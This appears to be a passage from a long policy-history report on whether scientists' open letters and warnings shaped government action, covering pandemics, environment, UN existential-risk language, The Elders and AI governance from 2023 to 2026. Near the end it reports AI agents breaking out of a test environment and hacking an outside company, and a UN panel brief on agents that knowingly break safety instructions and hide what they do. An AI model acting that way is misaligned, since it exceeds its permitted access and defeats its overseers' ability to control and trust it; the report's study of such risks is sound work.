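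On 31 December 2019, WHO learned of an outbreak of pneumonia in Wuhan. Governments had received the report only 15 weeks earlier, too little time to build a health system or even pass a budget, so their lack of preparation is weak evidence that the appeal was ineffective. But expert panels had made much the same requests as the board after the 2009 flu pandemic and again after Ebola, and governments had mostly left that advice unread or unfunded.

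Covid-19 produced the political will that the board had failed to create. In March 2021 more than twenty heads of government called for a pandemic treaty, and negotiations began the following year. WHO's member states adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement by consensus at the World Health Assembly on 20 May 2025. In committee the day before, 124 countries had voted in favour and none against, with 11 abstaining. The United States, which was leaving WHO, took no part. The board's 2019 report probably contributed little, because a treaty was not among its seven actions and the pandemic is enough to explain why countries agreed one.

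The assembly adopted the agreement without an annex on access to pathogens and the sharing of benefits, and countries cannot sign it until they agree on one. Under the proposed system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous outbreaks, and manufacturers that joined would set aside part of their vaccines and drugs for WHO to distribute. Poorer countries want firm guarantees of supply, which countries with large drug industries are reluctant to give. Countries were still negotiating the annex in late March 2026, according to International Health Policies' *IHP news 872* (2026). Once the annex is in place, the agreement will also need 60 ratifications to enter into force.

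### The World Scientists' Warnings

Kendall's warning of November 1992 cannot have caused the conventions on climate change and biodiversity, because governments had signed them five months earlier at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had also given officials more detailed advice on the climate in its first assessment, published in 1990. Later agreements such as the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement grew out of the Rio climate convention and the panel's assessments, so governments would probably have reached them without Kendall's warning.

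In November 2017 the ecologist William Ripple and colleagues published a sequel in *BioScience*, "World Scientists' Warning to Humanity: A Second Notice", which 15,364 scientists from 184 countries signed. It reviewed what had happened to the problems on Kendall's list. Since 1992 annual carbon dioxide emissions had risen by about 62 per cent, fresh water per person had fallen by 26 per cent, and populations of wild vertebrates had shrunk by 29 per cent. Among the trends it examined, only ozone depletion had clearly improved, and governments had agreed to deal with that five years before Kendall wrote.

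Ripple's group then listed 13 kinds of action, from nature reserves and less food waste to plant-based diets, smaller families and a different economy. Any of these might become policy somewhere, but no ministry or international body could adopt the whole list. The warning was very successful at recruiting scientists and getting press coverage, but no official could simply grant its signers' requests, as the NIH director could grant the one he received in 1974.

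Climate scientists have also written more specific letters. *Letters From Scientists to Policymakers*, by Gleick, collects several, including one from September 2016 in which 376 members of the US National Academy of Sciences warned of the harm that leaving the Paris Agreement would do. President Trump announced the following June that the United States would leave. Gleick, who was lead author on an earlier letter of this kind, writes that nobody can know for sure whether such letters motivate policymakers or are "just feel-good efforts for scientists".

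### Comparing the cases

| Case | A measure specific enough to adopt | An official body with power to adopt it | Cost to strong interests | Rivalry between states | A visible event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Yes, NIH | Low | Low, with weapons off the agenda | None |
| Ozone | Yes | Yes, national regulators, then treaty negotiators | Moderate, and falling | Mainly commercial | Ozone hole, 1985 |
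| Asteroids | Yes | Yes, the UN and its space committee | Very low | Low, without an authorising body | Chelyabinsk, after the drafting |
| Pandemics | In part | Only in part; most of the power lay with national treasuries | Moderate for treasuries, higher for drug companies | High | Covid-19, after the warning |
| Environment | No | No single body | Very high | High | Many disasters, none decisive |

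The cases differ most clearly in whether experts had a specific measure to propose and a body able to adopt it. They had both on recombinant DNA, ozone and asteroids, but lacked at least one on pandemics and the environment. Cost and rivalry were also lower in the first three cases, although ozone shows that governments will impose a moderate cost on a powerful industry when the benefits look large enough.

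Of the factors compared here, a visible event is the least useful for explaining which appeals succeeded. Berg's group succeeded without one. Covid-19, by far the largest such event, killed millions of people, yet the pandemic agreement that governments adopted was not yet open for signature. Disasters seem to help most when a proposal already exists and governments have a forum for negotiating it, as they did when new findings about ozone led them to tighten an existing treaty.

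Rivalry was low in some of these cases partly because people had left out the issues that would have provoked it. The Asilomar organisers left out biological weapons, and the UN left out the body that would have authorised asteroid missions. Experts who want a result can do the same, but they may end up with rules for only the safer part of the problem. For example, careful guidelines came to govern genetic engineering in academic laboratories while Soviet scientists used it to make weapons.

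The nuclear cases show that a specific request and a powerful addressee are not enough. Szilard's petition had both, since Truman could have changed the bombing orders, but it failed. The prospects for preventing mirror life look better. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that nuclear weapons already existed when scientists raised the alarm, and gave their owners a strategic advantage, whereas nobody has made mirror bacteria and they appear to have little use. Scientists in rival countries also agree about the danger. However, no international body has the power to forbid mirror bacteria, and so far the strictest rules have come from funders, who can refuse to pay for the research.

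Five cases cannot settle which of these conditions matter. If each condition is either present or absent, five conditions can combine in 32 ways, of which five cases can show at most five. The conditions also tend to occur together. The environmental warnings had vague demands, no suitable addressee and very expensive remedies, so nobody can tell from them which obstacle was decisive. A demand may also be specific because the problem is easy. Berg could ask for a committee because a committee was enough, and no one has found an equally simple request that would stop climate change.

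The choice of cases has the usual bias towards famous successes, and hindsight also distorts the ratings. People who know that Asilomar and Montreal succeeded tend to remember the obstacles as small, but CFC producers in the 1970s did not describe the cost of regulation as moderate. It would be fairer to have people who do not know the outcomes rate the conditions, and to include forgotten texts such as the 1992 article on mirror life.

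## Existential risk in UN documents and in The Elders' programme

Two New Zealand researchers, Boyd and Wilson, searched the UN's public Digital Library to find out how often international officials discuss threats to human survival. Their paper, *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers* (2020), counted 97 mentions of existential risks, of which 67 (69 per cent) concerned nuclear war. The remaining 30 concerned other dangers or existential risk in general. Boyd and Wilson considered this inadequate and urged member states to press for UN action on artificial intelligence, synthetic biology, geoengineering and supervolcanoes, comparable to existing efforts on nuclear war and asteroids.

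With a total of only 97, the choice of search terms matters a great deal. A search for "existential", for example, would miss a delegate's warning about the end of civilisation but would include a statement that rising seas are an existential threat to a single island state. The General Assembly also repeats many resolutions each year with almost the same wording, so one sentence can account for many mentions.

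The number of times UN documents mention a risk is also a poor guide to how much is being done about it. When Boyd and Wilson published their count, the UN's asteroid warning network and planning group had existed for years, although asteroids could account for at most 30 of the mentions. Nuclear war had the most mentions, yet several nuclear states were modernising their arsenals. According to Gordon's *Existential Risk*, a short commentary by a risk consultant, Boyd and Wilson wanted later work to go "beyond the statistics of rhetoric" and examine what people were actually doing.

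### Our Common Agenda

In 2020, on the UN's 75th anniversary, member states asked Secretary-General António Guterres for recommendations on the organisation's future. He responded in September 2021 with *Our Common Agenda*, which has a section on major risks. Guterres wrote that humanity had acquired the power to cause its own extinction at the start of the nuclear age. He added that new technology, climate change and diseases from animals now created "extreme, global catastrophic or even existential risks" in several connected areas. He wanted these risks defined more clearly but did not think governments should wait for that before acting.

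Guterres did not always use the term so carefully. Fin Moorhouse and Avital Balwit (finm and ab) summarised his report for the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to work out how to do the most good. They complained in *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)* (2021) that he had also called the ability to spread large-scale disinformation an existential risk to humanity. A count of mentions would give that remark the same weight as his passage on extinction.

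His proposals were more concrete than his definitions. He wanted a report on global risks every five years and an Emergency Platform. The platform would be a set of arrangements that started automatically in any large enough crisis and brought together governments, international banks, companies and scientists. He also proposed an envoy to speak for future generations, a declaration on their interests, and a Summit of the Future where governments could agree on such measures.

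### One sentence in successive drafts

Guterres had suggested holding the summit in September 2023, but governments held it a year later. The ambassadors of Germany and Namibia led the negotiations on its main outcome, the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024), and published drafts of the text. Both the first draft and the final version include a sentence about existential risk in their second paragraph.

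| Text, 2024 | How the drafters described the risks |
|---|---|
| First draft, 26 January | "a range of potentially catastrophic and existential risks" |
| First revision, 14 May | No such sentence |
| Second revision, 17 July | "a growing range of catastrophic and existential risks" |
| Third revision, late August | "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make" |
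| Adopted text, 22 September | Same as August |

The sentence about existential risk was missing from the United Nations draft of May because the negotiators had left out the whole preamble. That draft begins with the chapter on sustainable development. *Pact for the Future Rev-2 (Part 1)* (Surasky, 2024) recorded the preamble's return in July, so the sentence could have come back without anyone campaigning for it in particular.

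The drafters made the warning a little firmer by dropping "potentially", and in August they acknowledged human responsibility for many of the risks. But they weakened the next line. In July it had warned that the world might be "tipping irreversibly" into lasting crisis and breakdown, but by the United Nations draft of 13 September they had removed "irreversibly". The negotiators kept "existential" but removed the word closest to it in meaning, perhaps without having such a distinction in mind, since they never defined the risks.

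Governments adopted the Pact by consensus after a dispute. According to Global Policy Forum's *Down to the wire* (2024), Russia proposed an amendment against UN interference in domestic affairs and complained that there had been essentially no negotiations between governments on the text. The African states moved to take no action on the amendment, and the Assembly agreed. Russia did not object to the sentence on existential risk, which is in the second paragraph. But consensus on a document this long is weak evidence that every government had considered that sentence.

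### What governments attached to the sentence

The sentence contains no commitments. Those are in the numbered actions that follow. The United Nations draft of July listed 58 actions, and none of its headings mentioned existential risk as a category. The closest dealt with nuclear weapons, new technologies, the misuse of digital technology and "complex global shocks". The adopted Pact has 56 actions, and none covers existential risk in general.

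Governments recommitted themselves to eliminating all nuclear weapons but set no date and created no body to pursue that goal. A separate resolution three months later created the UN panel on the effects of nuclear war. Governments also agreed, in an annex called the Global Digital Compact, to set up a scientific panel and hold a global dialogue on AI.

The action on global shocks is all that remains of the proposed Emergency Platform. Instead of creating the platform, governments asked the Secretary-General to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response to such shocks within his existing authority. They also specified that an armed conflict is not by itself a complex global shock, although its effects might lead to one. The action therefore may not cover nuclear war, the subject of two thirds of the mentions that Boyd and Wilson found. In any case, an arrangement for responding to a crisis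 would do little to prevent extinction.

The Pact assigns no money to reducing existential risk, and as a General Assembly resolution it does not legally bind governments. In January 2024 its drafters planned a review of governments' progress by the end of the Assembly's 80th session, in September 2026, but in the United Nations text of 20 September 2024 they moved it to the start of the 83rd session, in September 2028. Until then, the fate of Guterres's original proposals is a better guide to progress.

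| Proposal in 2021 | Who could adopt it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Global risk report every five years | Secretary-General | First report published in 2025 |
| A new Scientific Advisory Board | Secretary-General | Working since 2023; advised on mirror life in March 2026 |
| Emergency Platform | Member states | Replaced by a request to consider improvements |
| Declaration on Future Generations | Member states | Adopted in 2024, without legal force |
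| Summit of the Future | Member states | Held in 2024, a year later than proposed |

A note in the first of these reports, the United Nations' *Global Risk Report*, credits the idea to *Our Common Agenda*, so it is unusually easy to trace the result back to the proposal. Guterres got his report and his advisory board in much the form he had wanted because he could largely create them himself, as the NIH director could create Berg's committee in 1974. Both only produce more advice, which governments can ignore. The measure that would have given the UN a new role in emergencies needed the agreement of member states, and they reduced it to a request.

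### How existential threats entered The Elders' programme

In *Strategy 2023-2027* (2023), The Elders chose to focus for five years on three threats that they called existential: climate change, pandemics and nuclear weapons. They added conflict, both as a danger in itself and because it makes the other threats worse. A 2022 review of their previous work had found that they were trying to do too much. They presented the new priorities at the Doomsday Clock announcement in January 2023. The group had 11 active members when it published the strategy, including Mary Robinson, the chair and a former president of Ireland; Ban Ki-moon; Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway; and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia.

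The Elders combine public statements with what they call private diplomacy, meaning confidential conversations with people in power. A private meeting with a president may matter more than an open letter, but it usually leaves no public record, so a search of published documents will probably underestimate the group's influence.

The Elders' strategy is also more specific than their public appeals. They planned to press the G7, a group of rich democracies, to keep its pledge to end inefficient fossil fuel subsidies by 2025, and they wanted a standing body of leaders to hold governments to their promises on pandemics. Anyone can check whether the subsidies ended or the pandemic body exists. On nuclear weapons, they aimed mainly to make the subject a higher priority and protect existing treaties.

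AI was not one of The Elders' programmes in January 2023. They mentioned it only among the technologies that leave leaders less time to decide in a nuclear crisis. At a board meeting in Seoul at the end of May, they added "uncontrolled" AI to their list of existential threats, explaining that the danger had become much more prominent since their previous gathering in October 2022. ChatGPT had appeared between the two meetings. The Elders asked for a new global system to manage AI, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites.

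In that statement they also cited the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction, published the same week, which shows that the appeal had reached them. It may not have changed their minds, since the board was already meeting to discuss AI and could have reached the same conclusion without it. But it gave them a list of company heads to quote, which they used to argue that the industry could not be left to regulate itself.

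The Elders asked world leaders to act on AI in February 2024, before reorganising their own work. Their *Strategy 2023-2027* (2024), updated that month, still had the original four programmes. Dating their interest in AI from the strategy would therefore give a date at least nine months too late.

### The letter and the campaign around the summit

The letter on long-view leadership came out on 15 February 2024. The National counted more than 130 political figures, celebrities, entrepreneurs and investors among the signers that day, including Gordon Brown, a former British prime minister. The number of prominent signers later passed 150.

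The signers asked leaders to agree on how to finance the move to clean energy, restart nuclear arms control talks, conclude an equitable pandemic treaty and begin building global governance for AI. Governments have since taken some action on three of the four requests. In November 2024 they agreed that rich countries would lead in providing poorer ones with at least $300 billion a year for climate action by 2035. They also adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which is still incomplete, and approved the AI provisions of the Global Digital Compact. Nuclear arms control has weakened with the expiry of New START.

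Three of the letter's four requests were met, but all three processes were already under way when it was published. The UN had long planned to set a new climate finance goal by 2025, and The Elders had noted that date in their strategy a year before the letter. Talks on the pandemic treaty had begun in 2022, and Guterres had proposed the digital compact in 2021. Only the arms control talks still had to be started, and nobody started them. The letter may have strengthened some delegations in the other three negotiations, but these outcomes are not evidence that it did.

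The Elders kept up the campaign until the summit. With the Future of Life Institute, they made a series of short films in which experts proposed solutions to each of the four threats, and they gave partner organisations material to promote the films before leaders met in New York. In the months before the summit, Robinson repeated The Elders' request for an international AI safety body. In *Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI*, she welcomed the cooperation between the United States and China at an AI summit in Seoul but pointed out that the commitments made there were voluntary. After the New York summit, The Elders welcomed the Compact's provisions for a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI and urged governments to carry them out, although these provisions were well short of the inspectorate The Elders had asked for in 2023.

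Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, succeeded Robinson in November 2024 and took part in the Doomsday Clock announcement of January 2025. In his introduction to *Long-View Leadership for Long-Term Threats* (2025), The Elders' review of 2024, he named the same four dangers as the letter and wrote that they could do irreparable damage.

By August 2026 The Elders had a programme page on AI, titled *Artificial Intelligence*. On it, the group says it wants governments, not companies, to govern the technology. The existential threats it mentions are nuclear and biological weapons made more dangerous by AI, and it also lists problems such as misinformation and mass unemployment. In 2023 the group had described the pace of unregulated progress itself as the existential threat. The newer description is closer to its older work on nuclear weapons and pandemics, and perhaps easier to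 discuss with a defence minister. It also includes less about people losing control of AI systems, the possibility that most alarmed the signers of the 2023 sentence.

### Where the UN's words came from

In September 2024, 193 governments acknowledged "existential risks". The phrase was already in the draft of 26 January, 20 days before The Elders' February letter warning of existential threats and four months before the Budva appeal, so neither text can have introduced it.

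They could still have influenced later changes. The words about "the choices we make" entered the Pact in late August, about three weeks after Singer's column appeared and after the Budva drafters had written that people create most of the risks to human survival. The timing fits, but the idea is too common to identify a source. Guterres had told governments in 2021 that "the choice is ours to make", and by mid-September 2024 the Pact's preamble also contained the sentence "The choice is ours." His report is a closer match, and every delegation knew the report. The ambassadors leading the talks wrote in a letter accompanying the August text that it reflected consultations and compromise proposals from delegations (United Nations, 2024). Crediting Budva would require finding one of those proposals and showing that its author had read Singer.

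In May 2023, long before the letter, the Canadian government's foresight unit, Policy Horizons Canada, predicted in *Global existential risks* that existential risks would be on the agenda of the 2024 summit. It attributed this to the fame of the idea's founders, the support of technology billionaires and effective altruists, and the standing of research institutes at Oxford and Cambridge. It did not credit any single open letter. It also reported growing scepticism about the idea and about the motives of some of its backers.

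The evidence is better for *Our Common Agenda*. In the United Nations' *Acknowledgments and selected references*, Guterres's office thanked people and organisations for written contributions that had "directly informed" the report, and listed other works it had used, including Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. The year before, the UN Development Programme had published Ord's essay "Existential risks to humanity" for its 2020 report on human development.

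Ord also advised directly on the 2021 report, to which the UN asked him to contribute as an outside expert, according to Moorhouse and Balwit. He stressed that "future generations" does not just mean young people, and that international institutions should prepare for dangers worse than Covid-19, including existential ones. Guterres made both points, distinguishing today's young people from future generations and writing about extinction in terms that reminded Moorhouse and Balwit of Ord's book. Ord later said he had never imagined seeing so many proposals of this kind in one UN report.

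The invitation, the advice, the reference and the matching text are fairly strong but not conclusive evidence that the UN took up Ord's ideas. Guterres had called climate change an existential threat as early as 2018, and Covid-19 would have pushed any Secretary-General to write about global disasters in 2021, so he might well have proposed a risk report and an emergency platform without Ord. The pairing of "global catastrophic" with "existential", which specialists use, is harder to explain without the involvement of someone from the field. Cremer and Kemp, who criticise the field in *Democratising Risk*, also observe that its ideas have entered the Secretary-General's reports, though they worry about how few people chose those ideas.

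The Elders appear on the same list, for a set of recommendations they sent to Guterres in 2021. If they influenced the UN's treatment of existential risk, they did so much more plausibly through those recommendations than through the 2024 letter. The list proves that his office received the recommendations, but not that it took any particular phrase from them. Guterres may even have influenced The Elders, since they put existential threats at the centre of their strategy 16 months after he published his report. They wrote in the strategy that the world was "approaching a precipice", which might echo Ord's title or simply be a common metaphor.

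Guterres's office also cited work linked to individual members: the 1987 report of the commission that Brundtland chaired, a 2013 report on future generations from Ban's time as Secretary-General, and a paper from Robinson's own foundation that argued for official guardians for future generations. Johnson Sirleaf later co-chaired the advisory board that Guterres appointed to develop his proposals before the summit. None of them did this work on behalf of The Elders, which suggests that former leaders may influence UN texts more through commissions and advisory posts than through the open letters that make the news.

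The drafting of the Pact also offers a more promising example of a public appeal. In January the negotiators included the phrase "transition away from fossil fuels", which governments had agreed at the UN climate conference the month before, but the July draft left it out. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Latest UN Pact commits to ‘transition away from fossil fuels’* (2024) reports that a group of states, hundreds of campaigning organisations and 77 world leaders and Nobel laureates called on the negotiators to address fossil fuels, and that the phrase was restored in late August. The appeal was specific, came before the change and was addressed to the people who controlled the text. But the states that made the same request had seats in the negotiations, so the laureates have to share the credit with them. Getting governments to repeat a promise they made eight months earlier is also far easier than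 obtaining a new one.

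## Warnings about AI and what governments did, 2023 to 2026

Governments responded to the warnings about AI faster than they had to most earlier appeals. Within five months of the one-sentence statement on extinction, the president of the European Commission and the British prime minister had both read it aloud in major speeches. Binding rules also followed in the EU, in two American states and, for a while, at the US federal level. The table lists the main official acts up to early December 2026 and the evidence connecting each to an appeal.

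| Date | Official act | Link to an expert appeal | Level of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Von der Leyen's speech to the European Parliament | Direct quotation | Official language |
| October 2023 | Sunak's speech and a British AI Safety Institute | Direct quotation, but the money came earlier | Official language; perhaps a share in the money |
| October 2023 | Biden's executive order | Timing only | Binding rule, until January 2025 |
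| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Timing only | Political commitment |
| August 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force | Slight, since the proposal dates from 2021 | Binding rule |
| August 2025 | UN creates a scientific panel on AI | Partial, through Guterres | Political commitment |
| September 2025 | California's law on the most capable models | Through the organisers of the 2023 statement | Binding rule |
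| June 2026 | Trump's executive order | None in the text | Binding on agencies, voluntary for companies |
| September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | A sentence on warnings by scientists and executives | Political commitment, weakly worded |
| November 2026 | Paris Call | AI companies among the signers | Political commitment |
| November 2026 | Guterres's request for a global framework | Years of earlier warnings, no single one | Official language |
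| November 2026 | Essay in the Chinese party journal Qiushi | None known | Official language |

Nothing on the list has reached the fifth level, a measured fall in the danger. Researchers have no measure of the danger from AI comparable to the number of nuclear warheads. The number of reported incidents comes closest, but better reporting would raise it even if the systems were becoming safer.

### A letter and a sentence

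The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause voluntarily. The laboratories did not pause, and no government imposed a moratorium.

The letter got one substantial official reply. On 17 April, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act wrote that they disagreed with the letter's more alarming passages but shared its core message that powerful AI needed significant political attention. They promised rules for the most capable models and asked von der Leyen and President Biden to convene a summit. The rules that followed can't simply be credited to the letter, because the Parliament's two lead negotiators had circulated a proposal on general-purpose models in mid-March, before the letter came out.

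The Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI on 30 May 2023. Ursula von der Leyen (2023), in her *2023 State of the Union Address*, read all of it to the European Parliament on 13 September. This was a clear case of uptake, since she quoted the statement exactly and attributed it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts". She then proposed a global panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and minimum global standards. Her proposals had other origins, however, as the Commission had put forward the AI Act in April 2021, and France and Canada had suggested an international panel on AI in 2018.

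In his *Prime Minister's speech on AI* on 26 October, Rishi Sunak (2023) quoted the same sentence. He was speaking at the Royal Society, which mathematicians would press to declare an emergency three years later. Sunak came close to giving the warnings as his reason for acting, saying that when so many of the biggest developers warned of these risks, leaders had a responsibility to take them seriously and act. He announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models and promised to propose an expert panel at the following week's international summit. He also told people not to lose sleep over extinction and said that Britain would not "rush to regulate".

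The dates complicate Sunak's account. His government had announced £100 million for the institute's forerunner on 24 April, five weeks before the statement, largely to help Britain build and adopt its own AI. In June, within three weeks of the statement, it made safety research the main task and appointed Ian Hogarth to lead the work. Hogarth was an investor who had published a long newspaper essay in April against the race to build "God-like AI". The statement may have contributed to the change of purpose, but Hogarth's essay came before it, as did Sunak's meeting with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They met on 24 May, six days before the Center for AI Safety published the statement, and that day the companies and the government jointly listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed.

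No one is quoted as linking an expert appeal to Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023. The order required companies training models with computing power above a very high threshold to tell the government about their safety tests. Its definition of these models included those that might evade human control through deception, so the scientists' fear did get into an American legal text. But the White House had been negotiating with the companies since the spring, and seven of them had accepted voluntary commitments in July. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, described another influence to the Associated Press. At Camp David, he and the president had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and Reed said that Biden came away with plenty more to worry about.

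Two days after the order, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, adopted the Bletchley Declaration at Sunak's summit. The signatories acknowledged that the most capable models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident, and agreed to keep meeting. They did not mention extinction. The declaration counts as a political commitment, though mostly to study the problem together.

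### What became of the promises

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. An executive order can bind companies within weeks, but the next president can revoke it just as quickly.

The British institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, still tests models but has no power to keep one off the market. Sunak's expert panel became the *International AI Safety Report*, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both appeals of 2023. The summits lost their original purpose more quickly. The organisers of the 2025 meeting in Paris called it an "action" summit, and the United States and Britain refused to sign its declaration. The 2026 meeting in New Delhi was an "impact" summit. Common Dreams (2026) reported that the American delegation there stood out for opposing centralised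 regulation.

The EU's AI Act is the strongest law of the period. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which the preamble says include loss of control over models that do not follow human intent. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 per cent of their world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These rules nearly failed. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing them with codes of conduct, partly to protect young European AI companies that the law might have hurt. Less than three weeks earlier, at the Bletchley summit, all three governments had signed a declaration about catastrophic harm, but it required nothing of them.

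California provides the best evidence linking an appeal to a law, though the link is more through people than texts. In February 2024 the state senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill that would have required developers to test their largest models for catastrophic dangers and to be able to shut them down. A co-sponsor was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the sentence on extinction nine months earlier. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September after heavy lobbying by technology companies and investors, and asked a group of academics for advice. They reported in June 2025, and on 29 September Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state.

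New York followed with a similar law, but both may be short-lived. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) described a bipartisan draft bill in Congress that would temporarily override some state AI laws, and noted that the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

### Two appeals in 2025

The Global Call for AI Red Lines had a deadline, which the 2023 sentence lacked. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, announced it at the UN on 22 September 2025. More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, and over 70 organisations asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, and on ways to enforce the agreement. They gave examples, such as putting AI in command of nuclear weapons, but left governments to decide what to prohibit.

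The closest thing to an official response came two days later in the Security Council, where American officials rejected putting AI under a central international authority and argued that the UN was the wrong place to manage it, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. They were responding to a week of speeches, and nothing suggests that they were addressing Ressa's signers specifically. By early December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, governments had agreed on no red lines. The appeal had drawn attention, and may have achieved a little more through Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI.

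The Statement on Superintelligence appeared a month after the red lines call and has collected far more signatures, but no government is known to have adopted the prohibition it asks for. In September 2026 Trump told the UN that people should say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial" intelligence, which he said sounded fake, as Kovac (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*. His use of the campaign's key term does not indicate support for the prohibition, which he has rejected more firmly than any other president.

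### The order of June 2026

In 2026 the best-documented influence on an American AI policy was lobbying by technology executives. In late May the White House invited company heads to the Oval Office to watch Trump sign an executive order on AI, then cancelled the signing. Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, had pressed Trump overnight to drop the order, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Sacks reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted". Trump said publicly that he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China.

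He signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. The May draft let developers voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before other trusted partners received them. The signed order cut this to 30 days. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Both versions ruled out any compulsory licence for new models, so the order's most important limit did not come from the lobbying. Some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines.

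The published text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is almost entirely about hacking. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models the scheme covers, based on secret tests of their skill at cyber operations. Trump gave national security as his reason and mentioned neither extinction nor any warning by scientists. Sacks's remark is poor evidence that experts had shaped the draft, because he was trying to discredit it and its contents look much more like the work of security officials who had seen how well the newest models could attack computer networks.

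### Incidents and warnings in September

On 1 July the UN's scientific panel warned in a preliminary report that unchecked AI progress could bring catastrophic risks. The panel estimated that the complexity of the tasks AI can do was doubling every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). Later that month OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an outside company that runs a platform where developers share models. Anthropic and Google disclosed incidents of their own.

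Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay on 12 September in which he asked AI companies to slow down and give independent evaluators complete access. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reports that Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly supported him. Less than four months earlier, Musk had helped stop a much milder, voluntary measure. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, called the fears overblown.

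Two days after the essay, Trump replied on social media that the threat was a "hoax" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Members of Congress were more worried than Trump but took no more action. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that companies could slow down on their own and that a moratorium would lose the United States its edge over China, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). There were several bipartisan bills, but none had enough support for a vote. A bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would make large developers publish plans for catastrophic risks, but would also suspend state laws on AI development for three years. Another, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers including loss of control, and one from Ted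 Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require a "kill switch". Several senators said that their party's policy lunch on 15 September had barely touched on the subject.

Trahan spoke to campaigners in Washington that same day at a "Pro-Human AI Assembly", which also featured Steve Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), an appeal from March, had the same theme, and its supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Support for AI appeals had spread well beyond computer scientists, but Trahan's bill was no closer to a vote.

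### The UN panel and its first brief

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued its first brief, on the Hugging Face break-in, on 21 September, as heads of government arrived in New York for the General Assembly. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio, who co-chairs it with Ressa, said that researchers had long named three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. All three had occurred together outside a laboratory that summer. The panel thought the first lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did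 not accept uncertainty as a reason to expect that people would keep control.

The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The UN does not review or approve their findings, but their reports must be "non-prescriptive" and may not cover military uses. The members can tell governments how dangerous something is, but not what to do about it. They therefore have an official standing that the signers of open letters lack, but cannot make demands that a government could grant or refuse.

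The warnings of 2023 contributed to the panel's creation. On 12 June 2023, 13 days after the one-sentence statement on extinction, Guterres told reporters that scientists and developers had compared the threat from AI to nuclear war and that the world had to take them seriously. He also announced an advisory body on AI. That body later recommended a scientific panel, governments agreed to one in the Global Digital Compact, and the General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025. But Guterres had already promised an advisory body on AI in 2020, so the warnings probably added urgency to an existing plan rather than starting it.

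Four days after the brief came out, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close links between the panel and donors who had helped finance the companies it was assessing. The rules that protect panel members from government pressure do not cover such links. The charge weakens the panel's standing as a neutral judge of the companies, but it gives no reason to think the break-in was less serious, since OpenAI itself had disclosed it.

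### The Call for Control

Also on 21 September, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway released *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The 22 signers at launch came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore. Von der Leyen, who had read out the sentence on extinction three years earlier, signed for the Commission. A 21st country had joined by the next day.

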